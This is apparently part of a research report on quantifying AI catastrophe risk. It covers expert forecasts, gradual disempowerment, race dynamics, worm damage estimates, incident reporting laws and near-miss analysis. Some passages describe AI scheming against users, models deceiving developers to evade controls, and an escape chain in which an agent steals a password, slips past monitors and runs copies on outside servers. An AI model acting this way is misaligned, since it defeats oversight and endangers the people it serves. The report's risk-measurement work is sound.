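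These findings come from public documents about a generic company, so they show where to look for problems but not what is wrong at any particular company. Other analysts might draw the system differently. The method that examines routine work assumes that nobody is deliberately working around the safeguards, so it would miss an AI that was doing so.

The methods do not show which hazard to address first. The researchers declined to rank the hazards because, without operational data, a ranking would give a "false impression of quantitative grounding". Declining was honest, but a company with fifty hazards and a limited budget still has to decide which ones to address.

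### What the numbers can support

The best argument for putting numbers on loss of control is that they show where people disagree. The superforecasters gave Carlsmith's first three premises a combined probability of about 42%, twice his own figure. But they put the chance of the other three, given the first three, at about 0.5%, while he put it at 25%. If the two sides had only called the risk "low" and "significant", they might have argued about how soon powerful AI would arrive, when they mainly disagreed about whether people could recover from serious failures. Part of the disagreement was over a partly ethical judgement, whether permanent disempowerment would be an existential catastrophe, which the superforecasters gave only a 40% chance.

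Verbal estimates are much easier to misunderstand than numerical ones. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) reports that the AI researcher Paul Christiano sees "meaningful risk" of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control very soon, which readers could take to mean 2% or 40%. The same month, *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* (CBS News, 2026) reported a figure that others can at least dispute. Policy preferences can't be converted into a probability either. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) covers a survey in which more than half of the AI researchers favour slowing or stopping frontier AI development, but a person might reasonably hold that view whether they put the risk at 1% or 50%.

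Numbers also allow comparisons. Assuming rapid AI progress, the median expert in the Forecasting Research Institute survey puts the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 10% and the chance of a catastrophe on the same scale from any cause at 15%. A government can see from these figures how those experts would rank AI against other dangers, even if both figures are badly wrong.

The argument against an overall probability is that, without an agreed mechanism, the number only restates an opinion. Saeri and colleagues make a similar point about their own results, which they describe as summaries of expert belief. Multiplying probabilities based on opinion can reveal inconsistencies, but neither that nor running a simulation thousands of times can supply missing evidence. The bowtie's narrow interval even suggests near-agreement about the risk, although informed reviewers' estimates of it differ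 by a factor of millions.

Because of this objection, the totals can't be used as safety limits. Saeri and colleagues note that many risk frameworks would treat a 10% chance of catastrophe within five years as intolerable. A regulator who applied that limit to misalignment would find the risk intolerable at their 17%, tolerable at their 9%, and far below the limit at the institute's 0.3%. The verdict would depend on how catastrophe was defined and which safeguards were assumed, before anyone had measured the AI itself.

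## Structural risks: no event to count

An AI agent escaping a company's control is an event that investigators can examine. Other harms might build up without such an event, through many lawful decisions that make sense to the people making them. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, argued that dividing AI risks into accidents and misuse leaves these harms out. When a system behaves in a way nobody intended, or someone misuses it, one engineer or user could have made harm much less likely by acting differently. A structural risk stays about the same when one person changes course, because the situation still pushes everyone else towards the choice that person abandoned. They compare it to an avalanche, where asking why the slope became so steep may be more useful than asking what set off the slide.

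Their historical example is the European railways of 1914. Because the timetables interlocked, governments had to mobilise their armies quickly and completely or not at all. Some historians think this helped cause the First World War, although the trains ran as designed and nobody misused them.

An apparent accident can also have structural causes. Before a self-driving Uber car killed someone in 2018, engineers had switched off its emergency brake because they feared that an oversensitive one would make the car look worse than its competitors. Commentators first blamed the car's vision system, but investigators later found that it had detected the victim early enough to brake. A count of crashes would include this one but miss companies that were under the same competitive pressure and had so far been lucky.

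### Nothing to multiply

The basic risk product multiplies actors, attempts, the chance of success and the harm per success. These terms don't fit a case like law firms that stop hiring trainees because AI does the trainees' work. No firm is attacking anyone, and a decision not to hire is not an attempt that succeeds or fails. The harm per firm also depends on how many other firms do the same. If one firm in ten stops hiring, trainees can go elsewhere and the profession may barely be affected, but if nine in ten stop, it may eventually run out of experienced lawyers.

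Researchers also have no agreed point at which the harm has happened, and no world without AI to use as a comparison. They cannot give AI to only half of a civilisation, as they could with beginners in a laboratory trial. If the share of national income that goes to wages fell from 60% to 55%, economists would argue about how much of the fall came from AI and how much from trade or weaker unions. Comparing countries that use more and less AI would help only partly, because their companies compete with each other.

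Murray and colleagues trace a particular sequence of events from cause to harm, and they do not claim that their method covers effects that cascade over time, such as labour market disruption. Most tests of AI models examine one model in isolation, so better tests would not fill this gap. According to Ziosi and colleagues, how to draw conclusions from such tests about impacts that emerge only when many systems and people interact is an open problem.

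Researchers can still ask experts for a probability. In the survey by Saeri and colleagues, experts gave competition between AI developers or states an average 16.6% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030 if nobody makes additional efforts to reduce the risk, and gave the centralisation of power an 18.0% chance. But the survey described competition as a race that makes unsafe releases more likely, so a disaster caused by a rushed, misaligned model could count under both competition and misalignment. The definition of a catastrophe also puts "authoritarian lock-in" on the same level as a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, which the researchers acknowledge may not be equivalent.

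### Institutions that need people less

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes how humanity could lose influence over its institutions without any AI trying to seize power. People steer these institutions deliberately, by voting and by choosing what to buy. They also have influence because companies need workers and customers, governments need taxpayers, and rulers need soldiers, who can refuse orders.

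AI could weaken this dependence one decision at a time. A company that insists on human oversight may lose business to one that lets AI decide faster. Companies that replace workers with AI gain money to lobby against limits on it, so people's loss of economic influence spreads to politics. Remedies can shift the problem elsewhere. If the state taxes AI profits and pays everyone an income, people depend on a state that needs them less. Kulveit and colleagues compare this with "rentier states", whose governments live largely on income such as oil revenue and have less reason to answer to their citizens.

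An analyst can put numbers on part of this process. Suppose a country taxes wages at 30% and all other income at 15%, and wages make up 60% of national income, roughly the US share for the past century. The government collects 24% of national income, three quarters of it from wages. If AI halves the wage share to 30%, the government collects 19.5%, 46% of it from wages. If AI has also doubled the size of the economy, total wages have not changed and the government collects over 60% more than before. The country looks prosperous even though its government depends much less on its workers.

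Kulveit and colleagues propose indicators for each of the three systems they study:

| | What analysts could track | What remains a judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Economy | AI's share of national income, the share of major company decisions that AI makes, AI spending that nobody supervises | Whether people can still direct what the economy produces |
| Culture | The share of popular content that AI creates, how many people have close relationships with AI | Whether AI is changing what people value |
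| State | How complex laws are, AI's role in courts, policymaking and security forces | Whether citizens can still change what the government does |

The step in the chain from dependence to influence is guesswork, because nobody knows how much political power workers lose when their share of tax revenue falls from 75% to 46%. Kulveit and colleagues list as open research questions where the tipping points are and how to distinguish AI that helps people from AI that displaces them. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) represents human influence on a scale from 0 to 1 but leaves open how that influence is divided among people. It also treats disempowerment as permanent only if people have lost every realistic means of recovering their influence, which no indicator could show in the year it happened.

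Measuring AI's effects on individual users does not measure structural risk. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) studies disempowerment in real conversations with AI and distinguishes it from the more permanent, structural kind that Kulveit and colleagues describe. A person who lets a chatbot make one decision may still make the next one alone, but a society may be unable to stop relying on AI once it has closed its training colleges.

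Specialists also disagree about whether the process would continue to the end. Kulveit and colleagues quote the AI researcher Andrew Critch, who saw an additional 50% chance that humanity gradually cedes control to AI in a way that leads to extinction. Jedlička (2026) objects in *Why do we need social singularity?* that such scenarios include only feedback that makes matters worse. People who fear for their jobs or freedom may organise, and their resistance could slow or reverse the process. It could also cause serious conflict before the most advanced AI arrives.

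Suppose people make all major business decisions today, and each year 5% of the decisions still in human hands pass to AI. After thirty years, people make 21% of all major decisions. If voters and unions push back, so that 5% of AI's decisions also return to people each year, the human share levels off near 50%. But after the first five years, the human share is 77% without the pushback and 80% with it, so early data could easily fail to show which path a society was on.

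### Pressure to cut safety work

An AI developer that spends three extra months on safety tests bears the burden of the delay alone, while much of the benefit goes to others. Anthropic's safety policy is a documented example of the resulting pressure. In 2023, the company committed to pausing development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place in time, but it dropped that commitment in February 2026. According to Williams and Freund's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company argued that less responsible developers could take the lead if it slowed down while others did not. Anthropic (2026) wrote that the strongest safeguards in its old policy might be impossible to implement without collective action.

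The change is not evidence that Anthropic's models became more dangerous. The company kept its existing safeguards, and the old commitment had an escape clause that applied if competitors did less. Williams and Freund already thought a pause was unlikely. They worry more that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

In September 2026, the four biggest AI labs endorsed slower development (Berkowitz, 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*). In theory, each could have slowed down immediately. *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (Huamani and Chan, 2026) reports that competition, the pursuit of profit and opposition from President Trump were obstacles to a coordinated slowdown. If the labs' leaders meant what they said, this is the situation Zwetsloot and Dafoe describe, in which changing one person's mind makes little difference.

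*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) provides some experimental evidence for the mechanism. Participants who were behind in a simulated race were more inclined to choose unsafe development. They also reacted to their opponent's earlier actions. The experiment shows how people respond when cutting safety helps them catch up, but it cannot show how much real companies gain from cutting it.

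Analysts could track the share of computing power and staff that each company gives to safety, the time between finishing a model and releasing it, and the tests it shortens or skips. They would need judgement to estimate how much a reduction in safety work increases harm. If a company cut testing from sixty days to thirty, records of earlier models might show how many serious flaws testers usually find in the second month, but not how many of those flaws would have led to a disaster, or how long the company would have tested without rivals.

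Competition makes other harms more likely, so it may fit better as an input to other risk models than as a risk estimated separately. A model of AI-assisted fraud, for example, could include the chance that competitive pressure leads a company to release an AI before its safeguards work.

### What bank supervisors do instead

Banking crises also grow out of many lawful decisions, and nobody can reliably predict when they will happen. Supervisors therefore measure exposures, such as how much each bank has lent against property and how much banks owe each other. They also run stress tests, which calculate how a bank would fare in a hypothetical severe recession. Suppose a bank has $100 billion of loans, adjusted for their riskiness, and $10 billion of its owners' money to absorb losses. Losing $6 billion in the recession would leave it with $4 billion, or about 4% of its loans, which is below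 the international minimum of 4.5%. The supervisor can then require the bank to strengthen its finances without estimating how likely the recession is.

Governments could measure dependence on AI in much the same way. They could record how many hospitals, courts and tax offices rely on the same AI model, as bank supervisors record how many banks have lent to the same borrower. They could also switch off the AI in one tax office for a week and count the cases its staff complete. If the staff completed 80% of the normal number one year and 30% three years later, the office would be losing its ability to work without AI.

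The threshold is much harder to transfer. A bank is insolvent once its losses exceed its capital, but human influence has no such threshold and no common unit like money. Bank supervisors can also compare their scenarios with many past crises, whereas no society has yet handed most of its work to machines. Even with these advantages, bank stress tests can fail badly. Ireland's two largest banks passed a European test in July 2010, four months before losses in the banking system forced the country to seek an international rescue.

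The supervisors may also change. A bank supervisor does not usually depend on the bank it tests, but a government that relies on AI for advice and administration might be one of the institutions that humans are losing control of. Kulveit and colleagues warn that gradual disempowerment could undermine the usual ways societies correct their mistakes.

Indicators can therefore replace a probability only for some purposes. A government could require every tax office to be able to handle 60% of its cases without AI, and enforce the rule without knowing the chance of a catastrophe. The 60% would be a policy choice, like a speed limit, not a known tipping point. But the government could not use the indicator to decide whether to spend its next $1 billion on tax offices or on preventing epidemics. People may also distort an indicator once it has consequences. Williams and Freund note that Anthropic's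 old policy gave the company a reason not to declare that a model had crossed a capability threshold, because that could trigger costly safeguards or a pause.

### Forecasts that depend on assumptions

Economists can still model what would follow if certain conditions held. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three companies racing from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each company gains commercially by arriving earlier but bears only part of the danger its speed adds.

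| | Time to reach the more advanced AI | Chance of catastrophe on the way |
|---|---|---|
| Companies race | 18 months | 75% |
| A common rule limits research by all three | 69 months | 4.1% |

The figures in the first row are assumptions that Gan took from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan then set the strength of competition so that racing companies would choose to move at that speed. The racing speed is therefore an input to the model rather than a prediction. The model calculates how much slower companies would go under a rule that maximised their joint payoff.

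The large fall in risk depends mainly on what safety research achieves in the extra time. In the model, each year of this research cuts the danger at every later level of capability by about 64%. After 18 months, the danger at a given level is 79% lower than without the research, and after 69 months, 99.7% lower. If researchers ran into harder problems as they went on, the benefit of delay would shrink. If they learned nothing, going slower would increase the risk, because people would spend longer with dangerous systems. The model also assumes that the danger ends once the more advanced AI arrives.

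Gan calls the numbers a scenario, not estimates, and tests how far the conclusions depend on them. Removing the commercial contest closes over 90% of the gap in risk between the race and the common rule if the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 75%, and 69% of the gap if that chance is 25%. These shares are smaller if Gan first makes each company in the model bear the full danger of its own research. Competition matters in all these cases, but its exact contribution is uncertain.

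In September 2026, six AI and chip companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which provides for safety audits but does not limit the speed of development. In Gan's model, such an accord does not slow the race. Release dates alone could not confirm this, because nobody can observe how fast the companies would have moved without the accord.

Researchers could also use history to make conditional forecasts. They could compare countries before and after they began to live on oil revenue, and estimate how much less accountable to citizens their governments became. This would quantify one of the missing steps in gradual disempowerment. But oil states still need human officials and soldiers, so the estimate would cover only the influence citizens lose when the government no longer depends on their taxes. Losing their other kinds of influence at the same time could have a much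 larger effect.

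## Estimating severity when likelihood is unknown

An analyst who cannot estimate how likely a disaster is may still be able to estimate its conditional severity, meaning how much damage it would do if it happened. The analyst describes one scenario in enough detail to estimate the damage, and states that the estimate comes without a probability. Otherwise, readers could easily mistake a detailed scenario for a forecast.

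### The reasonable worst case

The UK government plans for emergencies around scenarios of this kind. Its *National Risk Register 2026* (2026) is the public version of a classified assessment of the most serious risks to the country. For each risk, officials write a "reasonable worst-case scenario", which the government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) defines as the worst plausible version of the risk, excluding highly unlikely extremes. In the scenario for a pandemic caused by an unknown pathogen, for example, up to half the population falls ill.

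A reasonable worst case contains a judgement about likelihood, because someone has to decide which extremes are too unlikely to include. In the register, officials also score each scenario's impact from 1 to 5 and explicitly put its likelihood in one of five bands, from below 0.2% to above 25%. They judge malicious risks over two years and all others over five, because malicious threats can change much faster.

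The same band can therefore mean different annual likelihoods. The unknown pandemic is in the 5–25% band over five years, which works out at about 1% to 6% a year. Telecoms Tech News reports that a serious cyberattack on critical infrastructure is in the same band, but over two years that is about 2.5% to 13% a year.

Officials treat AI differently, classing its evolving impact as a "chronic" risk, one that does its damage gradually over many years, like climate change. The UK government's *Chronic risks analysis* assesses 26 such risks by a separate method. Departments must also show how AI could worsen the sudden emergencies in the register, such as cyberattacks. According to a parliamentary answer by the minister Dan Jarvis, loss-of-control scenarios are in the science department's own AI risk register (Jarvis, 2026, in *Artificial Intelligence*).

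An older government method paper, released by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024), appears to let officials leave out a risk if there is too little evidence to assess it. This keeps poorly supported estimates out of the risk register, but it could also exclude risks whose severity officials could have estimated without knowing their likelihood.

### What WannaCry and NotPetya cost

Even the damage from past attacks is uncertain. Halstead and Righetti base their figure of roughly $10 billion for NotPetya mainly on one academic study. That study added $1.8 billion of losses at eight companies to $7.3 billion of revenue lost further down their supply chains, which comes to about $12 billion in 2026 dollars. The total may be too low because the study left out Ukrainian companies, although three quarters of the infections were in Ukraine. It may also be too high because rivals probably picked up some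 of the lost sales. A cruder calculation, based on a Ukrainian minister's claim about the cost to the country, gives $2.6 billion.

Halstead and Righetti found no careful estimate of WannaCry's total cost. NotPetya cost about $17,000 per infected machine. At that rate, WannaCry's 230,000 infections would have cost about $4 billion, which they treat as an upper limit because WannaCry did less damage to each machine. Scaling up from an estimate of £6 million for English hospitals gives about $1 billion. But the government put the cost to the health service at £92 million, about 15 times the £6 million estimate.

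### WannaCry without its kill switch

WannaCry infected those 230,000 machines in about seven hours. The worm checked whether a certain web address was live, and stopped locking files if it was. A security researcher found this "kill switch" and registered the address, which largely ended the attack. Until then, the number of infections had been doubling about every 1.2 hours. If that had continued for *t* more hours, the total would have been

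infections = 230,000 × 2^(t/1.2)

Two more hours give about 730,000 infections, and eight more give about 23 million. (Halstead and Righetti's figures are 737,000 and 24 million; the difference is due to rounding.) They assume about $9,000 of damage per machine, so eight extra hours would have raised the cost to about $200 billion.

After 13 extra hours, the formula gives an impossible 420 million infections. Only about 400 million computers in use ran a vulnerable version of Windows, and many of those already had Microsoft's fix.

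A worm spreads more slowly as more of the machines it reaches are already infected. With a limit of 400 million machines, a standard S-shaped growth curve gives 205 million infections after 13 extra hours, about half the formula's figure. After eight hours it gives 22 million instead of 23 million, so this slowdown hardly affects the $200 billion estimate.

Defenders would have affected it much more, because every extra hour gives them time to disconnect machines and install the fix. An attacker could get around this by having the worm spread quietly and do its damage later, but such a worm is harder to write.

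The cost per machine would also fall. A company that has lost 10% of its computers may already have to shut down, so losing the other 90% adds much less damage. Technicians who have learned to clean a million machines can use the same methods on the next million. If each infection cost $2,600 instead of $9,000, the eight-hour worm would cost about $60 billion.

### Comparing the worst cases

Halstead and Righetti tried two other ways of scaling up from 2017, both based on a version of NotPetya that spread around the world. They then compared all three results with worm scenarios that the insurance market Lloyd's published in 2019, which is where the $2,600 comes from.

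| Method | Damage |
|---|---|
| WannaCry spreads for 2 to 13 more hours | $6 billion to $3 trillion |
| NotPetya costs the world 0.5% of its GDP, as a minister said it cost Ukraine | $408 billion |
| NotPetya destroys 5% of the world's computers, as an official said it did in Ukraine | $25 billion |
| Lloyd's three scenarios | $85 billion, $159 billion and $193 billion |

The $25 billion figure appears to be an arithmetic error. Five per cent of 2 billion computers is 100 million, and replacing them at the assumed $500 each would cost $50 billion. Either figure understates the total cost because it leaves out lost business. Both NotPetya calculations also depend on officials' claims in a single news article, in which the head of Ukraine's cyber police called such figures "rather arbitrary calculations".

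Lloyd's built its scenarios up from companies instead of scaling up a past total. An employee opens a malicious email, and a worm spreads through the company's network and sends itself to everyone in the infected machines' address books. Depending on the scenario, it reaches between 250,000 and 613,000 companies and roughly 30 to 73 million computers. In the mildest scenario, losses total $85 billion, including $50 billion in lost productivity and consumption and $8 billion for cleaning up the machines.

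These scenarios have weaknesses too. Lloyd's does not fully explain how it estimated lost revenue or the losses of companies that the worm never reached. It assumes that a typical affected company loses about 15% of its computers, whereas NotPetya infected 90% of the computers at one Ukrainian bank. A worm that can spread without anyone opening an email might also reach more companies.

Halstead and Righetti conclude that the worst versions of WannaCry and NotPetya could have done about $100 billion of damage in 2017. They reached this figure by judgement rather than by formula. For a worm today they use a range of $10 billion to $150 billion, because defences have improved. The first method alone gave a range of $6 billion to $3 trillion, which they narrowed by considering how worms spread and how companies respond, without needing to know how likely an attack is.

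### Decisions that need no probability

Planners can estimate how much capacity an emergency would require from its severity alone. Suppose a worm locks 600,000 computers in a country's hospitals, and a technician can restore 20 a day. Restoring them all within 30 days would take 1,000 technicians. If the country has 300, its health ministry can calculate that it would be 700 short without knowing how likely an attack is.

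Much of this preparation is useful whatever the cause. The UK government says it prepares for consequences that many risks share, such as disruption to essential services. A hospital that loses its computers needs paper forms and extra staff whether the cause is a worm, a faulty software update or an AI agent.

Insurers can use severity estimates to limit their exposure, much as bank supervisors do with stress tests. Suppose an insurer has $4 billion to pay claims and covers 200 companies for up to $50 million each. If they all use the same software, one worm could lead to $10 billion in claims. Lowering the limit to $20 million would keep the insurer solvent even if every client claimed in full. But the insurer would still need to estimate the probability of such an attack to set its prices.

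A government also needs probabilities to decide which of two equally severe disasters is more urgent. The UK guide describes both the unknown pandemic and a national power outage as catastrophic, but calls the pandemic's likelihood high and the outage's low.

Suppose a $2 billion flood has a 20% chance of happening each year, so its expected annual loss is $400 million. A $100 billion computer worm has an expected annual loss of $100 million if its annual probability is 0.1%, and $1 billion if it is 1%. A government that ranked the two by severity would put the worm first in both cases, even though the flood has the larger expected loss in the first.

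### The break-even probability

For a single precaution, an analyst can turn the question around and ask how likely the disaster would have to be for the precaution to pay for itself. If the precaution costs *C* a year and would prevent a share *s* of the damage *D*, the break-even probability per year is

p* = C / (s × D)

Suppose a government could spend $500 million a year on faster security updates and backups that would halve the damage from a very large worm. If the worm would otherwise cause $100 billion in damage, the break-even probability is $500 million divided by $50 billion, or 1% a year.

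| Damage from the worm | Break-even probability per year |
|---|---|
| $10 billion | 10% |
| $85 billion (Lloyd's mildest scenario) | 1.2% |
| $100 billion | 1% |
| $193 billion (Lloyd's most severe scenario) | 0.5% |

Officials now have to judge only whether the probability is above or below a threshold, which is easier than estimating it. The precaution pays for itself in all of Lloyd's scenarios if the chance of such a worm is above 1.2% a year, and in none of them if it is below 0.5%. Officials need a better estimate of the damage or the probability only if they are not confident that the chance falls outside that range. The historical base rate of about 13% a year is not enough to make this judgment, because it counts worms that cost $1 billion or more.

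The threshold also depends heavily on how well the precaution works. If it prevented only a tenth of the damage, the break-even probability for the $100 billion worm would rise from 1% to 5%. But faster updates would also reduce losses from smaller attacks, which lowers the threshold. The calculation compares only expected losses, so a government that especially wants to avoid catastrophes might buy the precaution even if the probability is below the threshold.

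### Loss of control has no typical severity

A worm can infect only so many computers, which puts a rough ceiling on its damage. Loss of control has no comparable limit short of human extinction. The mildest cases are contained incidents like those of summer 2026, which the UK's AI minister described to Parliament (Narayan, 2026, *Artificial intelligence update*). If an AI system escaped human control, regaining control could be expensive or even impossible, according to ASIS International's *2026 international safety report*. Ahmed (2026) mentions warnings of the most severe outcome, an "extinction-level event", in *U.K.'s AI lead calls for countries to ‘harden and build defenses’*.

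The break-even calculation gives wildly different answers across this range. Suppose a precaution costs $1 billion a year and would prevent all of the harm. The table values each death at about $8 million, roughly the US government figure that Righetti used for epidemics:

| Outcome | Damage | Break-even rate |
|---|---|---|
| Contained incident | $10 million | 100 incidents a year |
| Widespread disruption | $100 billion | 1% a year |
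| One million deaths | $8 trillion | one in 8,000 a year |
| Human extinction | $66,000 trillion | one in 66 million a year |

The precaution would almost never be worth its cost if it prevented only contained incidents, but to prevent extinction it would be worth the cost even at probabilities too small for anyone to tell whether the true figure was above or below the threshold. Almost any other precaution would pass this test if someone claimed it would prevent extinction. The dollar figure is also doubtful, because economists derive the value of a life from how people treat small risks to themselves, and the figure leaves out future generations. A permanent loss of human power that killed nobody would have no obvious price.

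The average severity of a loss of control depends on how likely each outcome is. Suppose that every loss of control ends either in a contained incident or in extinction. The average damage is about $66 trillion if one in a thousand ends in extinction, and about $66 billion if one in a million does. An analyst who leaves out the probability of losing control therefore still can't estimate the average severity, because the probability that a loss of control ends in extinction is also unknown.

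A reasonable worst case is no easier to choose. Specialists disagree so widely about the chance of an existential catastrophe that some would exclude extinction as far-fetched and others would consider it the main danger to plan for.

Planners can still pick a narrower scenario. For example, an AI agent might copy itself to 10,000 rented servers and disrupt hospital computers for two weeks before technicians find every copy. An analyst could estimate how many operations would be cancelled and how many staff would be needed, much as they could for a computer worm. The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) announced work in October on how to respond to serious incidents involving AI agents, but gave no probability. It warned that a major incident could unfold faster and spread more widely than the emergencies governments usually plan for.

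Several scenarios are better than one when the outcomes vary this much. In July, the UK's Government Office for Science published five scenarios for the future of AI so that departments could test their policies against each (Aldane, 2026, *UK government sets out five AI scenarios to stress-test policy*). A department could do the same with loss of control, for example by checking whether its emergency communications would work if an AI agent had disrupted the phone network for a day, a week or a month. It could then fix the weaknesses it found, but adding up the costs of these scenarios would not measure the severity of losing control.

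## What evidence would extend quantification

A government can plan for a disaster without knowing how likely it is, but to choose between disasters it usually needs probabilities. Four kinds of evidence could replace some of the guesses in today's estimates:

| Evidence | Missing input | Where it would help most |
|---|---|---|
| Incident reports with a count of opportunities | Base rates | Cybercrime, AI agents that exceed their authority |
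| Analysis of near misses | The chance that a small failure becomes a large one | Large cyberattacks, loss of control |
| Outside access to AI companies | How often safeguards fail, and whether they fail together | Loss of control, theft of models |
| Scored forecasts | How much weight each forecaster deserves | The dates when dangerous capabilities arrive |

### Counts and denominators

A count of incidents is hard to interpret without a count of the opportunities for them to occur. Forty unauthorised actions a year by AI agents would be one per 50,000 tasks if the agents did 2 million tasks that year, but one per 10 million if they did 400 million.

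A count can also rise while the danger per hour falls. Here are invented figures for a whole industry:

| | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Reported incidents | 40 | 60 |
| Hours that agents worked | 20 million | 120 million |
| Reported incidents per million hours | 2 | 0.5 |
| Share of incidents that anyone notices | 20% | 80% |
| Actual incidents per million hours | 10 | 0.6 |

Reported incidents rose by 50%, even though agents became about sixteen times safer per hour. The share of incidents that people notice is the hardest of these figures to obtain. A company could estimate it by planting fake violations in its logs and counting how many its monitors find, though real violations may be harder to spot.

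Hours are also a crude measure of opportunity, because an agent without internet access cannot attack an outside website however long it runs. A more useful report would give separate totals for hours with internet access, hours with access to passwords, and hours when the agent could act without human approval.

Regulators have collected denominators before. For years, California required companies testing self-driving cars to report their miles driven as well as how often a human took over. The companies differed in which takeovers they counted, so their rates were still hard to compare.

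### What companies must report

The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most advanced general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay. Serious incidents are those that lead, directly or indirectly, to a death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights. The Code of Practice gives companies two days to file a first report on disrupted infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach (including a model that copies itself out of the company), ten for a death and fifteen for most other serious harm.

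California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, gives frontier developers 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services, or 24 hours to alert an authority if someone is in imminent danger. The law lists four kinds:

- unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) that results in death or injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised
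- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury
- a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and shortens the deadline to 72 hours.

These laws could eventually supply the numerator of a base rate for severe incidents. None of them requires companies to report the denominator, the number of hours or tasks their models worked, so regulators would have to ask for it separately. Most near misses also fall outside the definitions. In California, only the fourth kind of incident can qualify if nobody was harmed. The hacking incidents at Anthropic injured nobody, and the agents did not try to hide their actions, so the incidents may not have met the state's definition.

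From 2027, California's office must publish an anonymised summary of incidents every year. If the first one lists no incidents, readers will not know whether the companies had none, failed to notice them, or judged them to be below the threshold.

### Public trackers

The AI Incident Database, run by a nonprofit, collects news stories and other public reports of harm from AI. The OECD's monitor finds incidents by scanning the news automatically. Such trackers can establish that a kind of harm has happened, and they help analysts write realistic scenarios. They are poor at measuring how often harms happen, because journalists cover what is new or shocking and may not report the thousandth deepfake fraud.

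The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, has tried to log scheming, in which an AI covertly works against the people it is supposed to serve. It searched conversations posted on X and found nearly 700 cases between October 2025 and March 2026, and the monthly number rose about fivefold. AI may have misbehaved more often, but people may also have used agents more or posted more of what they saw. If use had tripled and users had become 1.5 times as likely to post, the rate of scheming per task would have risen by only about 11%. The search also misses what happens inside companies and any scheming that worked well enough for the user not to notice.

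### Near misses at nuclear plants

The US nuclear regulator, the NRC, uses events that harmed nobody to quantify risk. It set up its Accident Sequence Precursor programme to do this in 1979, after the Lewis group criticised the Reactor Safety Study. A precursor is a less serious event thought to lie on the path to a catastrophe.

Nuclear plant operators have to report events such as the failure of a safety system. NRC analysts enter the event into a risk model of that plant, treat the failed equipment as certain to fail, and leave everything else at its usual failure rate. The model then gives the conditional probability of core damage, the chance that the event would have damaged the core.

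Take the invented plant with two diesel generators and a steam-driven pump. Suppose the grid fails and the first generator does not start, but the second one works and nothing else happens. The second generator normally fails 2% of the time and the pump 10%, so the conditional probability is

1 × 1 × 0.02 × 0.1 = 0.002

or one in 500. If whatever stopped the first generator might also have stopped the second, the figure is higher. With the shared causes estimated earlier, the second generator fails about 4.5% of the time when the first has failed, which gives roughly one in 220.

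The method also works when equipment breaks but isn't needed while it is broken. Suppose an inspector finds that one generator had been out of order for a month. If the grid fails once every twenty years, the fault added about eight in a million to the chance of core damage. The NRC counts anything above one in a million as a precursor and anything above one in a thousand as a significant one. In 2002, inspectors at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten through nearly all of the thick steel in one part of the reactor's lid. The NRC put the added probability of core damage at about six in a thousand.

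The NRC can therefore gather evidence every year, even though no American power reactor has had core damage since 1979. But the accuracy of the results depends on the plant's risk model, which may leave out hazards such as fires.

### What AI would need to copy this

Suppose an AI agent inside a company obtains a password it should not have. Analysts want to know the chance that it would have gone on to run a copy of itself on outside servers for at least a week. The monitor would have to miss the attempt (10%), staff would have to react too late (20%), and the server provider would have to notice nothing (5%). Multiplying these invented values gives 0.1%. If the company had 30 such events in a year, the chance of at least one lasting copy would be about 3%.

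To make this calculation with real numbers, analysts would need three things that nuclear engineers have: near-miss reports from companies, agreement among specialists on the steps that lead from a stolen password to a lasting copy, and measurements of how often each safeguard fails *after the previous one has failed*. They would have to repeat those measurements whenever the model or the safeguard changed. If an agent could work out what the monitor misses, the 10% would be far too low.

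The method could estimate the frequency of serious escapes, such as a copy that survives for a week, because investigators could recognise them. But nobody can put a comparable number on the step from such a copy to a permanent loss of human control, so the method could not estimate the probability of catastrophe. It should work better for attacks on power grids, because engineers already know most of the steps between a break-in and a blackout, and utilities can test their defences one at a time.

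### Evaluators inside the companies

AI companies already hold many of the missing values. Until recently, outsiders mostly tested finished models shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught problems that arose much earlier in development, such as the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, another AI company. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (September 2026) recommends continuous assessments by evaluators with employee-like access to systems, staff and documents, with detailed public reports at least every quarter.

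In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR had begun receiving this kind of access. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six evaluators can use internal tools much as Anthropic's own risk teams do. Anthropic cannot veto their findings, but it can require them to remove sensitive information in predefined categories, and it decides what belongs in those categories.

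In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November 2026, METR reports that Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, not just information in the predefined categories. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. METR was free to disclose this and to share its main conclusions about risk.

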